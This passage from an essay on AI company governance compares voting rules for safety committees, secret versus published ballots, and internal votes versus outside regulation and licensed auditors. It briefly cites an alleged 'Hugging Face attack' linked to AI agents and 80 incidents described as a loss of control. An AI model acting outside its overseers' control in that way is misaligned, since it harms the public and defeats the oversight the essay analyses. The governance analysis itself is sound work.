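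These safeguards don't work if the company doesn't put the question to a vote. In 2022 Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting its ethics board about them, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board that meets only at the company's request can't respond to an emergency. A charter could list the decisions that must come to the safety committee and let any one member call a meeting. Management would try to argue that its plan wasn't on the list, so the list would need to cover large training runs and internal use as well as public releases.

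Proxy voting, where an absent member asks someone else to vote for them, is an easier problem to fix. A board can ban it, as Meta's Oversight Board does. If proxies were allowed, a controlling party could collect them without persuading anyone at the meeting.

### Counting a bloc as fewer votes

Supermajority requirements make it harder for a captured bloc to pass a motion but easier for it to block one. Connection-weighted voting is meant to reduce a bloc's power to do either, by giving people with close ties less combined weight than the same number of unconnected people.

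Quadratic voting, which Schuett and colleagues list among the options for ethics boards, gives each person a budget of credits, and casting n votes on one question uses n² credits. One person needs 16 credits to cast four votes, but four people who coordinate can cast one vote each and use only four credits between them. Connection-weighted schemes reduce this advantage by treating shared group memberships or similar past choices as signs that people are acting together. Joel Miller, Glen Weyl and Leon Erichsen developed one such scheme in 2022, and Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has used a version to distribute grants.

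For a company board, the simplest version gives directors who always vote together a single vote between them. The table again assumes that three of seven directors are a captured bloc and that each of the other four is right 70% of the time.

| Rule | Bad releases stopped, when the bloc wants the release | Dangerous models halted, when the bloc opposes the halt | Good releases blocked, when the bloc wants to obstruct |
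|---|---|---|---|
| Four votes for anything | 24.0% | 24.0% | 76.0% |
| Five votes for anything | 65.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Five votes to release, three to halt | 65.2% | 65.2% | 100% |
| Bloc counts as one vote, three of five needed | 65.2% | 65.2% | 34.8% |

If the bloc always favours release, requiring five votes to release and three to halt works just as well as counting each of its three directors as a third of a vote, and nobody has to identify the bloc. Weighting does better if the bloc might also obstruct. If the three directors turn out to judge independently, weighting lowers the board's accuracy only from 87.4% to 85.9%.

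But somebody must decide who belongs to the bloc. Voting records are little help because boards split as rarely as the Israeli ones did, so most pairs of directors would look like a bloc. Captured directors could also disagree on minor matters to look independent. Ties such as a shared employer or who appointed a director are easier to observe, but a director could then lose voting weight because of an old job rather than anything they had done. The power to set the weights would itself be worth capturing. A fixed rule in the charter, such as one vote for all the directors a founder appoints, is cruder but harder to manipulate. Delaware would allow this because a charter can give directors unequal votes, but a founder who benefits from full votes has no reason to agree.

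### Secret or published votes

A secret ballot makes it hard to punish someone for voting no or reward them for casting a decisive yes vote, and the cheapest forms of bribery depend on doing so. It also lets a captured director vote for a dangerous release and claim afterwards to have opposed it. Publishing the votes lets outsiders blame that director, but it also lets the controlling party check that the director voted as it wanted. Secrecy is also hard to keep on a small board, because a unanimous result reveals every vote, and an hour's discussion reveals most of the votes when the result is split.

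Whether a board should publish its votes or keep them secret depends on who would otherwise know them. If the chief executive is in the room, the controlling party can already see the votes, so the board may as well publish them. Secrecy is more useful if the committee meets alone. Even then, publication after a few years would give members a reason to cast votes they could defend, but also a reason to be bland, as the Federal Reserve's transcripts suggest.

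A board could also vote twice, first anonymously before the chair speaks and then on the record after discussion. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s to combine expert forecasts, also begins with anonymous answers so that nobody copies the most senior person. If a board were five to two against a release in the first vote and unanimously for it an hour later, a trust or regulator that saw both counts would know to ask what had changed. Members might have been honestly persuaded, or they might have been threatened. However, a controlling party that expected the anonymous vote could make its threats before it.

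### Would regulation make the votes unnecessary?

All these safeguards need the consent of the people they restrain, unless the law imposes them. A founder can refuse to adopt an outside nominator, and a board that accepts one can often remove it later by amending the charter with the founder's votes. Some people therefore think an outside regulator should make the main decisions. Directors also owe their duties to the company, and many of the people a dangerous model could harm have no connection to it.

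Amodei argued in June 2026 for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder. He compared this to aircraft inspection. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government itself to review the most advanced models and has argued that outside audits alone are not enough. The FRONTIER Act takes a middle course, with the Commerce Department licensing private verifiers. The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which promotes this approach, argues that verifiers would compete to improve their methods and that the government could revoke the licence of one whose work failed. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported the plan.

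An outside regulator has the advantage that no founder can vote it out, and it can treat harm to the public as more than a business risk. California has also sued OpenAI, and according to ITPro, the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI will contest the case, but none of its internal votes could have led to a public hearing of that kind.

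Defenders of internal votes can reply that regulators face many of the same problems. Dal Bó's cheap method of bribery works on regulatory commissions as well as company boards. Presidents choose agency heads and have become more willing to dismiss them. A private verifier depends on fees from the industry it inspects, and the Amuse on X newsletter asks what would happen if only three firms were qualified to inspect. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examine the market for verifiers every year, which would at least reveal such a shortage.

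Regulators are also further from the work. An agency that inspected only finished models would have been too late to act on the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, whereas a safety committee with its own staff could have asked about the agents' message board in May. Even a good regulator would need someone inside the company who could stop a training run at any time and had nothing to gain from letting it continue.

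This reply justifies keeping the votes, but not delaying legislation because of them. Caputo, who proposed independent safety teams inside the companies, thought some outside regulation would be necessary even if the companies adopted his plan. Votes and legislation can also support each other. A law could require a safety committee to approve every major training run, make it a crime to mislead the committee, and let a regulator see how each member voted. A founder could still choose the committee's members unless the law also covered appointments.
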